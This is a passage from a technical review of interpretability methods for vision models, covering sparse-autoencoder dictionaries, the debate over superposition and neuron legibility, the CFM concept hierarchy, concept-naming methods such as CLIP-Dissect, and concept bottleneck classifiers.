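$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here â₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries. Early entries therefore tend to learn general concepts, and later ones learn details. This works against absorption, because if an early "bird" entry switched off for red-winged birds, the first few entries could not reconstruct them. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) combines Matryoshka with BatchTopK on the patches of a CLIP model and finds pairs of general and specific concepts, such as "ship" and "sailboat".

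These choices have a large effect on how many concepts an explanation contains. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on patch vectors from DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer (trained on images without labels). They picked the version of each design whose entries best matched labelled objects. The ordinary SAE used 379 entries per patch and left 17% of the variance unexplained. A TopK version used 64 and left 21% unexplained, while a Matryoshka version used 6.5 and left 59%. A list of six or seven concepts is short enough to read, but it would omit most of what the patch vector contains.

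### Dictionary size and dead entries

The user chooses the size of the dictionary, as with the number of concepts in NMF. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, but it may also split a concept into finer ones, such as replacing "bird" with a separate entry for each kind of bird. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) focuses on this problem. Splitting also makes naming the entries more expensive. De Santis and colleagues, who pay for a multimodal language model to name and label every concept, limit the dictionary to four times the number of channels, while work on language models has used dictionaries up to 256 times the number of channels.

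Many entries never activate. Once an entry's score is zero for every training input, small changes to its weights don't change the loss, so ordinary training can't revive it. Others activate so rarely that they contribute almost nothing. De Santis and colleagues count how many training images activate each entry, then remove the rarest ones, stopping before recovered loss drops by more than about 1%. This makes sense for a bottleneck, but it could delete the concept an auditor most wants to find, such as a watermark that appears on 20 photographs in a million and so hardly affects average loss.

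### What SAEs have found in vision models

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which polysemantic neurons had first caused problems. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the orientations covered by the known ones. They also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive study of a self-supervised model. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,000 entries on DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet images and 8 active entries for each patch or special token. The SAE captured more than 88% of the variance. DINOv2 has no categories of its own, so they added linear classifiers for three tasks and worked out which concepts each one used. Because the classifiers are linear, a concept's average contribution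 to a category is its average score times the dot product of its direction with the category's weights.

The tasks relied on largely different concepts. For outlining objects, all of the top 50 concepts followed edges and contours. Although the model had not been trained on depth, the concepts important for estimating it fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows, and to changes between sharp and smooth texture.

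In classification, one of the most important concepts for rabbits, foxes, cats and many other categories was active everywhere except on the animal. The concept disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so it wasn't a background detector. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heatmap of one would wrongly suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass.

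Hundreds of concepts appeared only on the registers, which are extra vectors that the model processes alongside the patches. These concepts tracked properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. Only one concept was exclusive to the class token, and it was the same in every image.

The dictionary differed somewhat from what the theory predicts. Three entries were active throughout the dataset and encoded position (left, right and bottom), so the activations weren't entirely sparse. Directions clustered instead of spreading out at near right angles, and some came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The pairs arise partly because an SAE's scores can't be negative, so a single axis running from white to black has to appear as two entries.

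Fel, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a patch combines several mixtures of landmarks, for instance "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours, and that concepts are regions around these landmarks rather than directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) raises a related problem in language models. He steered a model towards four different tasks by adding different amounts of a single direction. If image networks behave similarly, a change in a concept's score could change what the concept means as well as how strong it is.

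Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reached a less encouraging result on DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They tested whether a short description of an entry predicts where it will be active:

1. Cut images into 16 squares and have a captioning model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and activation strengths from five images in which the entry is strongly active, and ask it for the common concept.
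3. Give it the captions from ten other images, and ask it to predict the strengths from that concept.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The SAEs explained 89–99% of the variance, but their average correlations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The captions may explain some of the low correlations, because they discard visual detail. Many of the SAEs were also not very sparse. The ordinary ones had about half of their entries active, and the TopK ones about a fifth. A third design, matching pursuit, picks entries one at a time, based on what is still left to reconstruct. It had less than 1% of its entries active and scored highest in six of the nine comparisons. The results are therefore weak evidence against well-tuned SAEs, but they strongly suggest that accurate reconstruction doesn't make concepts readable. The usual measures of quality also mostly did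 not agree with each other or with this test.

### Do two runs find the same dictionary?

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. If the concepts depended only on the network, most entries in one dictionary should have a counterpart in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the language model Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries and found that runs shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

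Later results vary widely with the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of entries were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. One likely reason is that allowing more active entries per input creates more combinations that rebuild it equally well. Longer training helped with 64 and 128 active entries, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that it does not eliminate the instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the encoder and decoder having separate weights, and reports a training method that makes dictionaries from different runs more similar.

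A single run may be enough to spot the unreliable entries. In *Neighbor Crowding*, six statistics from one run ranked a stable entry above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A module could use these statistics to show a reliability warning beside each concept.

All these figures come from language models, but Fel, Wang and colleagues treat instability as a problem for vision too. They use a method from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which makes every dictionary entry a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. In practice, they reduce the activations to 128,000 cluster centres and build the entries from those. *Archetypal SAE* also reports that the method extracts finer concepts, such as a rabbit's ears, face and paws.

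The constraint that makes the concepts stable can also exclude directions the network uses. Suppose wheels and road always appear together in varying amounts, so that the activations range from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Every weighted average of these points contains some wheel and some road, so the pure wheel direction, (1, 0), is unavailable even if the network uses it. Two runs might therefore produce exactly the same wrong concepts.

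### Was superposition a mistake?

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a place in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination that later neurons could read. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) because no later neuron reads the combination.

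According to a Chinese-language article about the essay by Gao Yunyi (2026), Cammarata thinks the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the jets from a fireboat, while round things lower its activation. Older tools had misled researchers because they synthesised images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Fur and whiskers appeared in these images because InceptionV1 had trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs.

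Cammarata attributes the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons to InceptionV1's architecture, which overloaded the later layers. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas the original study had found almost none. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, but neurons did not combine unrelated things.

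The essay replaces superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to those it already responds to. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If you saw only the first and last stages, you would call the neuron polysemantic.

This is a serious challenge, but it has limits for explaining an existing network, because the clean network has a redesigned architecture. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, though the least legible neurons responded to related concepts rather than random ones. The percentages also depend on what counts as one concept, as conceded in the essay. "V shape" is a good description if it predicts the neuron's response to new pictures. Otherwise, it may just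 be a phrase broad enough to cover both cats and cars.

According to Gao, Cammarata also reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons remained interpretable but covered more, with one replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is a lenient test of superposition, because curves and circles are common in photographs and sharing neurons helps mainly with concepts that rarely occur together.

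### Evidence from language models

Most of the work that followed concerns language models. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert layers to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few neurons as SAE entries.

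In November 2026, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

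In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 items is too long for anyone to read, even if each neuron is perfectly clear.

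### The case for decomposition

Direct comparisons between SAE entries and neurons in vision models have produced conflicting results. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated pictures for 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE entries and had an automated judge rate them. Only 28% of the neurons passed, and the SAE entries did substantially better. According to Gao, Cammarata found the reverse, as SAE entries responded to a range of things several times broader than neurons did. Neither result is conclusive, because the first comparison was a small pilot and Cammarata's main point is that results for neurons depend on the tool used.

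A stronger argument for dictionaries is that modules connect to a vision transformer's patch vectors and class token, which belong to its residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, because it has to carry everything that later layers need, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would be too noisy. The stream's 768 numbers aren't neurons in Cammarata's sense, and there is little reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that DINOv2's concepts were spread across many of these numbers, which is compatible with MLP neurons being free of superposition.

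So the dispute affects some modules more than others. On a vision transformer's patch vectors, a learned dictionary is a reasonable choice whoever is right, though a module could instead read the neurons inside the MLPs directly. On ResNet-50, the 2,048 channels before the classifier are proper neurons because they have just passed through a ReLU. Anyone who trains an SAE there should first check whether it improves on the channels themselves. Shone and Dunlap's test is also easy to adapt there, because the classifier's weights show whether a channel that responds to cats and cars raises both classes' scores.

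A comparison between neurons and dictionaries should use the same interpretation tools for both. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) warns that comparing vision models by their neurons can mislead, because the amount of superposition may differ between models. Comparing them by their dictionaries can also mislead, because the results may depend on the dictionary's settings.

Neurons have a clear advantage for explanation because they are part of the network. They need no reconstruction and are the same every time somebody examines it, so a module that reads them can't introduce directions of its own. It can still attach the wrong description, as with InceptionV1's most famous neuron, whose description for years was "cats and cars".

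## Locating and naming the concepts

A dictionary entry is a list of several hundred numbers. To use it, people need a heatmap showing where it is active and a word or phrase describing it. The heatmap or the label can be wrong even if the dictionary describes the network well. Most methods rely on a second model, usually CLIP, to supply the words, so a label may depend more on that model than on the network it is meant to explain.

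### Heatmaps from patches

Pooling removes location because different arrangements of scores can have the same average. If a "beak" concept scores 8, 0, 0 and 0 in the four cells of one image (a clear beak in one corner) and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in those of another (a faint pattern everywhere), both images have a pooled score of 2.

If the grid is still available, a user can score each cell. With a plain dot product, the cell scores average to the pooled score. With an SAE they may not, because it sets negative scores to zero. For example, if two cells score 3 and −3 for "beak" before this step, the pooled score is 0 and the pooled list omits the beak, but the map still shows a beak with a score of 3. A user can instead trace the pooled score back to the pixels with a heatmap method, which takes an extra pass through the network and adds that method's errors.

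A module that scores every patch separately avoids both problems, because the scores already form a heatmap. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced one such module, PatchSAE, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. It has 49,152 entries, reads the eleventh of the twelve layers of a CLIP transformer, and produces a 14 × 14 map for each entry. In two photographs of hens in different settings, one entry was active on the hen in both, and others marked differences between the photographs, such as a net. Another entry responded to the printed word "MILK".

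Lim and colleagues list the concepts in a whole image by counting the patches in which each one is active. This favours concepts that cover a large area. Sky that covers 80 patches will outrank an eye that covers one, no matter how strongly the eye activates its entry or how much it matters to the prediction.

Because transformers mix their patches, even this kind of map may not mark the relevant pixels.

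### Locating concepts from a supplied list

Two recent bottleneck models locate concepts that a language model has listed in advance. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces the first, SALF-CBM. It relies on the fact that drawing a red circle on a photograph shifts CLIP's description of it towards whatever is inside the circle. They draw the circle at 49 positions on each training image and measure how well CLIP matches each version to each concept phrase. On ImageNet this means running CLIP more than 60 million times. A single linear layer then learns to predict the resulting maps from the backbone's features, and a classifier uses the pooled maps.

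SALF-CBM reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with a similarly sparse classifier. Its heatmaps also matched hand-drawn outlines of objects better than Grad-CAM's, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 58.3% versus 53.3%. For that test, however, Benou and Riklin Raviv replaced the concept list with the names of ImageNet's categories. The result therefore shows that the method can locate a whole object, such as a goose, but provides little evidence about whether it can locate a part, such as a beak. Because the maps learn from CLIP's similarities, they show where CLIP would place a phrase, as far as the backbone's features allow.

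The second is a plug-in by Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, which forces each concept into a small region during training. It finds the cell (μ_x, μ_y) where a concept scores highest and multiplies the map by a mask centred there:

$$m(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu_x)^2 + (v-\mu_y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, the mask keeps 61% of a neighbouring cell's score and 1% of the score of a cell three steps away. Training starts with a wide mask and gradually narrows it, while a loss term penalises any difference between the map before and after masking. On bird photographs, the error relative to labelled body parts fell from 6.89 to 0.96. Accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. The average satisfaction score of 20 participants rose from 0.15 to 0.32.

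The mask narrows around the highest cell even when that cell is in the wrong place. The mask also guarantees compact maps, so their compactness isn't evidence that the original network relied on small regions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for concepts such as "background", and that automatically generated labels may not match the patterns the model uses.

### How CFM works

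CFM, the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP patches by Wittenmayer and colleagues, discovers concepts, then locates, links and names them. The team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics presented it in September 2026, according to the idw press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026).

CLIP's patch vectors are noisy, so CFM first smooths them by averaging each one with those of similar-looking patches. DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, provides the similarities, but a small layer trained on 1,000 images predicts them so that DINO doesn't have to run. The SAE, trained on about two billion patches, then rebuilds the smoothed vectors from a dictionary of 8,192 entries, with an average of 12 active per patch. The dictionary has six nested groups, the first with only about 65 entries.

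CFM links concepts by checking which ones are active in the same patches. If A_jp is the strength of concept j in patch p, the link from concept i to concept j is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\ i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

Suppose "alloy wheels" is active in four patches with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and "motor car" is also active in the first three. The link from "alloy wheels" to "motor car" is then (4 + 3 + 2) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.9. This is above CFM's threshold of 0.75, so "motor car" becomes a parent of "alloy wheels". The reverse link is weak because most patches of a car contain no wheel. If CFM counted whole images instead of patches, "field" could become a parent of "cow".

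The rule only requires the parent to be active nearly every time the child is. Some resulting links connect a whole to its parts or a category to its subcategories. Others are looser, such as "electricity" with the children "solar panel" and "charging". Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the hierarchies it produced.

They then used the language model GPT-5.5 to judge 1,000 of the links from example images. It rated both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent and child in 376 of those. CFM had the direction right in 300 of the 376, or 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a decent result for direction, but GPT-5.5 found no clear hierarchy in nearly half of the coherent pairs, so many links are probably associations that happen to pass the threshold.

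### Names that take parents into account

The simplest way to name one of CFM's dictionary directions is to take the phrase with the nearest CLIP vector, as DN-CBM does. This works for the general concepts in the first group but fails for many of the later ones, because a later entry in a Matryoshka SAE only has to supply what the earlier entries leave out. For example, the nearest phrase to the entry for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a line of laptops.

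To see how this can happen, suppose "potatoes" has the direction (1, 0) and the later entry (0, 1), while the phrase "baked potato" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "Inspiron" (0.1, 0.99). The later entry alone has a similarity of 0.99 to "Inspiron" and only 0.6 to "baked potato". But in pictures of baked potatoes both entries are active, say with strengths 4 and 3. Their sum, (4, 3), points exactly towards "baked potato" and has a similarity of only 0.67 to "Inspiron".

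CFM therefore names concept j by comparing phrases with

$$v_j = b + \alpha\left(w_j d_j + \sum_{i \text{ parent of } j} C_{ij}\, w_i\, d_i\right)$$

Here the d's are dictionary directions, the w's are average strengths in the 30 patches where concept j is strongest, b is the decoder's offset and α is 1.33, which the researchers chose by trial. The vocabulary combines common words, words that people have rated as concrete, and frequent words and word pairs from image captions. The researchers put each entry into sentence templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives, because CLIP is otherwise biased towards nouns.

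A concept's name now depends on the links as well as the dictionary, so a false parent can make the name less accurate. Even correct parents may make it too general. Several descendants of "sun lounger" received overly general names, although Wittenmayer and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary or CLIP itself was the cause.

### How well CFM locates concepts

Two of the measures for CFM compare its maps with regions that people outlined and labelled. Locality uses the concept that best overlaps each labelled region in each image, while consistency requires the same concept to match a label across all images. CFM scored 44.3% on locality for object parts but only 15.3% on consistency. So one of its 8,192 concepts usually overlaps reasonably well with the head in a particular photograph, but no single concept matches heads in general. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because a good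 "beak" concept overlaps only partly with a region labelled "head".

CFM did better than PatchSAE and SALF-CBM on both measures. Still, the variants that Wittenmayer and colleagues trained on ImageNet show that locality alone is a poor guide:

| Version | Locality, parts | Consistency, parts | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CFM | 43.4% | 15.4% | 41.4% |
| Without smoothing | 43.2% | 11.8% | 28.3% |
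| 6 active concepts per patch | 39.9% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| 128 active concepts per patch | 50.2% | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty | 48.0% | 2.8% | 41.3% |

The ordinary SAE has better locality than CFM but almost no consistency. When many entries are active in every patch, one of them is likely to fit any given region by chance.

The second row shows that without smoothing, consistency drops by about a quarter and segmentation by about a third. A good part of CFM's performance on both measures therefore comes from how DINO groups patches, not from CLIP. That is fine for building a useful vision model, but anyone studying where CLIP itself represents a concept should also look at the unsmoothed patches.

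DINO also makes the C² score harder to interpret, because the score uses DINOv2, DINO's successor, to check whether the regions a concept marks are similar. Smoothing raised the score from 0.442 to 0.561, but on a measure that uses human labels instead, smoothing made concepts cross more region boundaries.

### How people and language models rated CFM

In an online study, five people rated the consistency of each of 908 concepts and 92 random mixtures of images. For each concept, they saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with its heatmaps. They judged more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of raters gave a score of at least 3 out of 5. Rarer concepts were rated slightly more consistent than common ones.

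The researchers excluded anyone who gave a random mixture a score above 3. This removes careless raters, but it also guarantees that the rest score the mixtures low, so the exclusion itself creates part of the difference between concepts and mixtures. Five top images also can't show what a concept does at weaker activations, or whether it has gaps caused by feature absorption.

The evidence on names is weaker. When other participants described the concepts in one or two words, their descriptions were closer to CFM's names than to names drawn at random, which is an easy standard to meet. In a second test, GPT-5-mini judged whether the ten top concept names for a photograph described anything in it. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than random names from its own list. The corresponding advantage was 26.2 points for a rival Matryoshka module and 20.4 for DN-CBM.

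That test checks whether a name matches something in the picture, rather than what the concept responds to. A concept that responds to plates but is named "table" will pass on most photographs of dinner, because they usually show a table too.

A captioning test measured more directly whether CFM's names help find the right concept. The researchers trained a language model to caption images from CFM's rebuilt patch vectors, then tried to remove an object from the caption by switching concepts off. Google's Gemini chose the concepts by searching their names, so bad names would have led it to the wrong ones. Switching off the chosen concepts removed "cat" from 78% of captions that had mentioned one, compared with 19% for steering with CLIP's own vector for the word. For "fork", CFM's concepts succeeded in 24% of captions and CLIP's vector in 62%. On average, CFM's concepts did better by 5 points,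 so its names are useful for finding the right concept but unreliable for some objects.

### What CFM gives up in accuracy

A linear classifier on CFM's concepts reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's ordinary features (a linear probe). On the scenes of Places365, CFM was slightly ahead, at 55.4% to 55.1%. DN-CBM, which doesn't locate its concepts, reached 79.5% on ImageNet. For these tests, Wittenmayer and colleagues dropped the cut-off that keeps only about 12 concepts per patch, so weak activations that a short explanation would omit can contribute to the 78.9%.

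CFM lost even less in segmentation, which labels each part of an image with the best-fitting word from a list. Its average overlap with the correct regions across eight benchmarks was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the same smoothed features without the dictionary. Its explanations are also most direct in this task. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, a patch's similarity to "boat" is the sum of the active concepts' contributions and a fixed offset.

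A larger dictionary helped classification a little but lowered the C² score:

| Entries | ImageNet | Places365 | Segmentation | C² score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 78.2% | 55.5% | 41.1% | 0.488 |
| 8,192 | 78.6% | 55.6% | 41.3% | 0.465 |
| About 16,000 | 78.6% | 56.0% | 40.8% | 0.418 |

(The ImageNet figures differ from the 78.9% above because they come from a CLIP model with different weights.) Larger dictionaries add so little accuracy that a user who mainly wants explanations could reasonably choose the smallest one.

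### Naming concepts outside CLIP

Comparing a direction with text vectors works only in CLIP's space. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one alternative is to compare the network's activations with CLIP's scores on the same images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) runs thousands of unlabelled images through the network and records how strongly each one activates a neuron. It then uses CLIP to score the images against 20,000 common English words and names the neuron with the word whose scores best match its activations. The same procedure can name a concept direction, because it requires only one activation value per image.

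The choice of matching rule makes a big difference. The one that worked best is a refinement of

$$\log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where B is the set of images that activate the neuron strongly, p(t | B) is how well the word t fits them and p(t) is how well it fits images in general. Suppose a neuron responds to graduation ceremonies. "People" fits those images with a probability of 0.6 and "graduating" with 0.5, but across all images the figures are 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 1, "people" scores 0 and "graduating" scores 1.6. Without the second term, "people" would win.

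The correct description of a neuron in the final layer is known, because it is the name of the neuron's category. On a network trained to recognise scenes, CLIP-Dissect picked exactly the right word for 58% of the 267 neurons tested, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, an older method that requires images with labels for every pixel. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, evaluators considered CLIP-Dissect's description a good match 65.5% of the time. Its accuracy also depends on the word list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, its names for ImageNet's categories scored 0.97 with the category names as the list and 0.53 with the 20,000 common words.

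Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, instead translate the network's features into CLIP's space. They pass the same images through both models and fit a linear map:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \sum_x \lVert W^\top f(x) + b - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here f(x) is the network's feature vector for image x. The map needs no labels, and it allows any phrase to be compared with the network's features. Self-supervised transformers, which are trained without labels, sorted images into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. In the other direction, Moayeri and colleagues translated the classifier's weights for each category into CLIP's space and used a language model to turn them into a word. People judged the word relevant to the category in 92–95% of cases, depending on the network.

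On handwritten digits, most networks did barely better than chance, probably because training on ImageNet had not required them to tell digits apart. A linear map from ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers to the 512 in CLIP's shared space also loses information, because it must send at least 1,536 independent directions to zero. A concept that lies along one of these directions has no counterpart in CLIP, and a concept that lies partly along them loses that part before it is named.

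### Asking a multimodal language model

Word lists limit the names a method can give to concepts, so *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) uses a multimodal language model to describe them instead. The method takes the 50 images that activate a neuron most strongly, keeps the 36 that are most similar to one another according to CLIP, and arranges them in a grid. GPT-4V (2023) then describes what the images have in common.

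It produced a description for 99 of the first 100 neurons in a ResNet-50's final layer. FALCON, an earlier method that draws its words from a large collection of image captions, produced 11 when Hoang and colleagues ran it. These figures count all descriptions, whether or not they were correct. The neurons for the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead all got the name "sharks", and the neuron for tench, a freshwater fish, got "people holding fish".

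The neuron for harvestmen was labelled "spiders", an understandable mistake because harvestmen are long-legged arachnids that people often confuse with spiders. But ImageNet has separate categories for several real spiders, including tarantulas. A user who trusted the label would expect the neuron to respond to tarantulas, when it is meant to distinguish harvestmen from them. FALCON's words for the same neuron included the correct one, "harvestman", but only after "people" and "person".

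Keeping only the images that look alike can also hide a neuron's second meaning. If 36 of the 50 top images showed cats and 14 showed cars, the label would be "cats". Showing the language model some images that don't activate the neuron should help it avoid labels that are too broad. For example, tarantulas among the inactive images would rule out "spiders".

### Testing a name with new images

Hoang and colleagues test whether a neuron's proposed name predicts its response to newly generated images. A language model lists five siblings of the named concept (other members of the same broader group) and writes captions that contain either the concept or a sibling, but not both. An image generator turns these captions into 50 examples and 50 counterexamples. The score is the share of all example–counterexample pairs in which the example activates the neuron more strongly. For a CLIP neuron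 named "nfl team merchandise", the counterexamples included tennis outfits, and the score was 0.984.

The siblings make the test demanding. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 for golden retrievers, 1 for other dogs and 0 for everything else, and someone has named it "corgi". If corgis are compared with random animals, the corgi has the higher activation every time, and the wrong name scores 1.0. If they are compared with five other breeds, including the golden retriever, the corgi has the lower activation in every comparison with a golden retriever and the higher one in about half of the comparisons with the other four breeds, so the score is about 0.4. The correct name, "golden retriever", would score 1.0.

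But if somebody called the same neuron "dog", the siblings would be cats and horses, and almost every dog would score higher than they do. The test is therefore much better at catching names that are too narrow, or narrow in the wrong way, than names that are too broad. It would reject "spiders" for the harvestman neuron only if the language model happened to include harvestmen among the siblings. "People holding fish" is even harder to test. Pictures of people holding other things would probably confirm the name, but the informative picture is one of a tench with nobody around.

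Nor does a high score establish that the network uses the concept.

### Starting from the names

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order and fix the names before looking for the directions. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, is a variant of NMF. For each category, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then locates them with SALF-CBM's red circles. The resulting similarities become the table of strengths, S, and the method learns only the directions W:

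$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - SW \rVert^2$$

The method leaves the network frozen. To explain a new image, it keeps W fixed and finds the strengths that best rebuild the image's activations, without using CLIP. Fitting a category takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for FACE, but the method also needs about 15 seconds to generate the phrases.

On 500 ImageNet categories, predictions from the rebuilt activations always matched the network's own. Restoring the most important concepts first recovered the prediction faster than with FACE (0.973 compared with 0.952), but removing them did less damage (0.902 compared with 0.939). On photographs of diseased retinas, the method had the highest removal score of the four tested, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE.

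When Akash and colleagues let the method learn the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, the removal score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. They may be right, but FACE and CRAFT scored 0.939 and 0.808 without language, so the low score is partly due to the particular factorisation they compared against. A better control would keep the red circles but use 25 irrelevant phrases, because a score still near 0.9 would show that the words weren't what helped.

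The names are also less reliable than the design suggests. CLIP ties "pointy ears" to particular positions while the method learns the directions, but for a new image the concept strengths come only from the network's activations and can differ greatly from CLIP's similarities. Akash and colleagues welcome this as evidence that the network determines which concepts are kept, but it can also mean that a direction no longer matches its label. Because the phrases come from a language model, the method, like TCAV, also misses concepts that were never proposed.

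### Concepts without a word

Some concepts have no good name in any vocabulary. A network may respond to a curve at a particular angle, to a texture between fur and grass, or to the left side of the image. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the animal, take a whole sentence to describe.

Any method that picks the closest phrase will return one even when none fits. CFM gave some shapes and textures the names of objects that look similar, including "pigs knuckles". Such a label is worse than none because it looks like a discovery about the network, and someone checking a classifier could spend a long time trying to explain it.

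Naming concepts with a language model has a partial safeguard, since GPT-4V tended to decline when the images had nothing obvious in common. The raters who named CFM's concepts could also answer "NA". A module could likewise leave a concept unnamed when even the best phrase fits poorly, or when the name fails on generated images. It could then show a number, the heatmap and a row of examples, including some from weaker activations. This takes longer to read than a word, but it lets users see what they are being asked to interpret.

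## Making predictions pass through discovered concepts

A side branch can find, locate and name a concept that the network doesn't use, since no later layer takes the branch's output as input. In a bottleneck, the concept scores are the classifier's only input, so setting "curved beak" to zero changes the score for "hawk" by an amount you can calculate. However, the "curved beak" score may not measure beaks, and the original network may have reached its answer differently.

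### A classifier that people can read

Bottlenecks built on discovered concepts usually end in a linear classifier. For example, if "hawk" has a weight of 1.5 for "curved beak" and −0.5 for "webbed feet", a photograph that scores 2 and −1 on those concepts gets 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 points for "hawk". Developers often scale the scores so that zero is the average, which is why missing webbed feet can count in favour of "hawk".

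With 2,648 concepts and ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such a classifier has 2.6 million weights, far too many to read. Training therefore adds a penalty on the weights w:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum w^2 + \alpha \sum |w| \right)$$

α is typically 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty depends on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes small weights to exactly zero. Raising λ leaves fewer concepts in each explanation and usually lowers accuracy.

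### How M-CBM works

M-CBM, the sparse-autoencoder bottleneck by De Santis and colleagues, turns a trained network into a bottleneck model. The backbone stays frozen throughout.

1. **Extract.** An SAE learns to rebuild the backbone's pooled activations. Its dictionary has 512 entries for birds, 512 for skin lesions and 8,192 for ImageNet, with about 8, 17 and 39 of them active per image.
2. **Prune.** The researchers remove entries that are rarely active and hardly affect the recovered loss.
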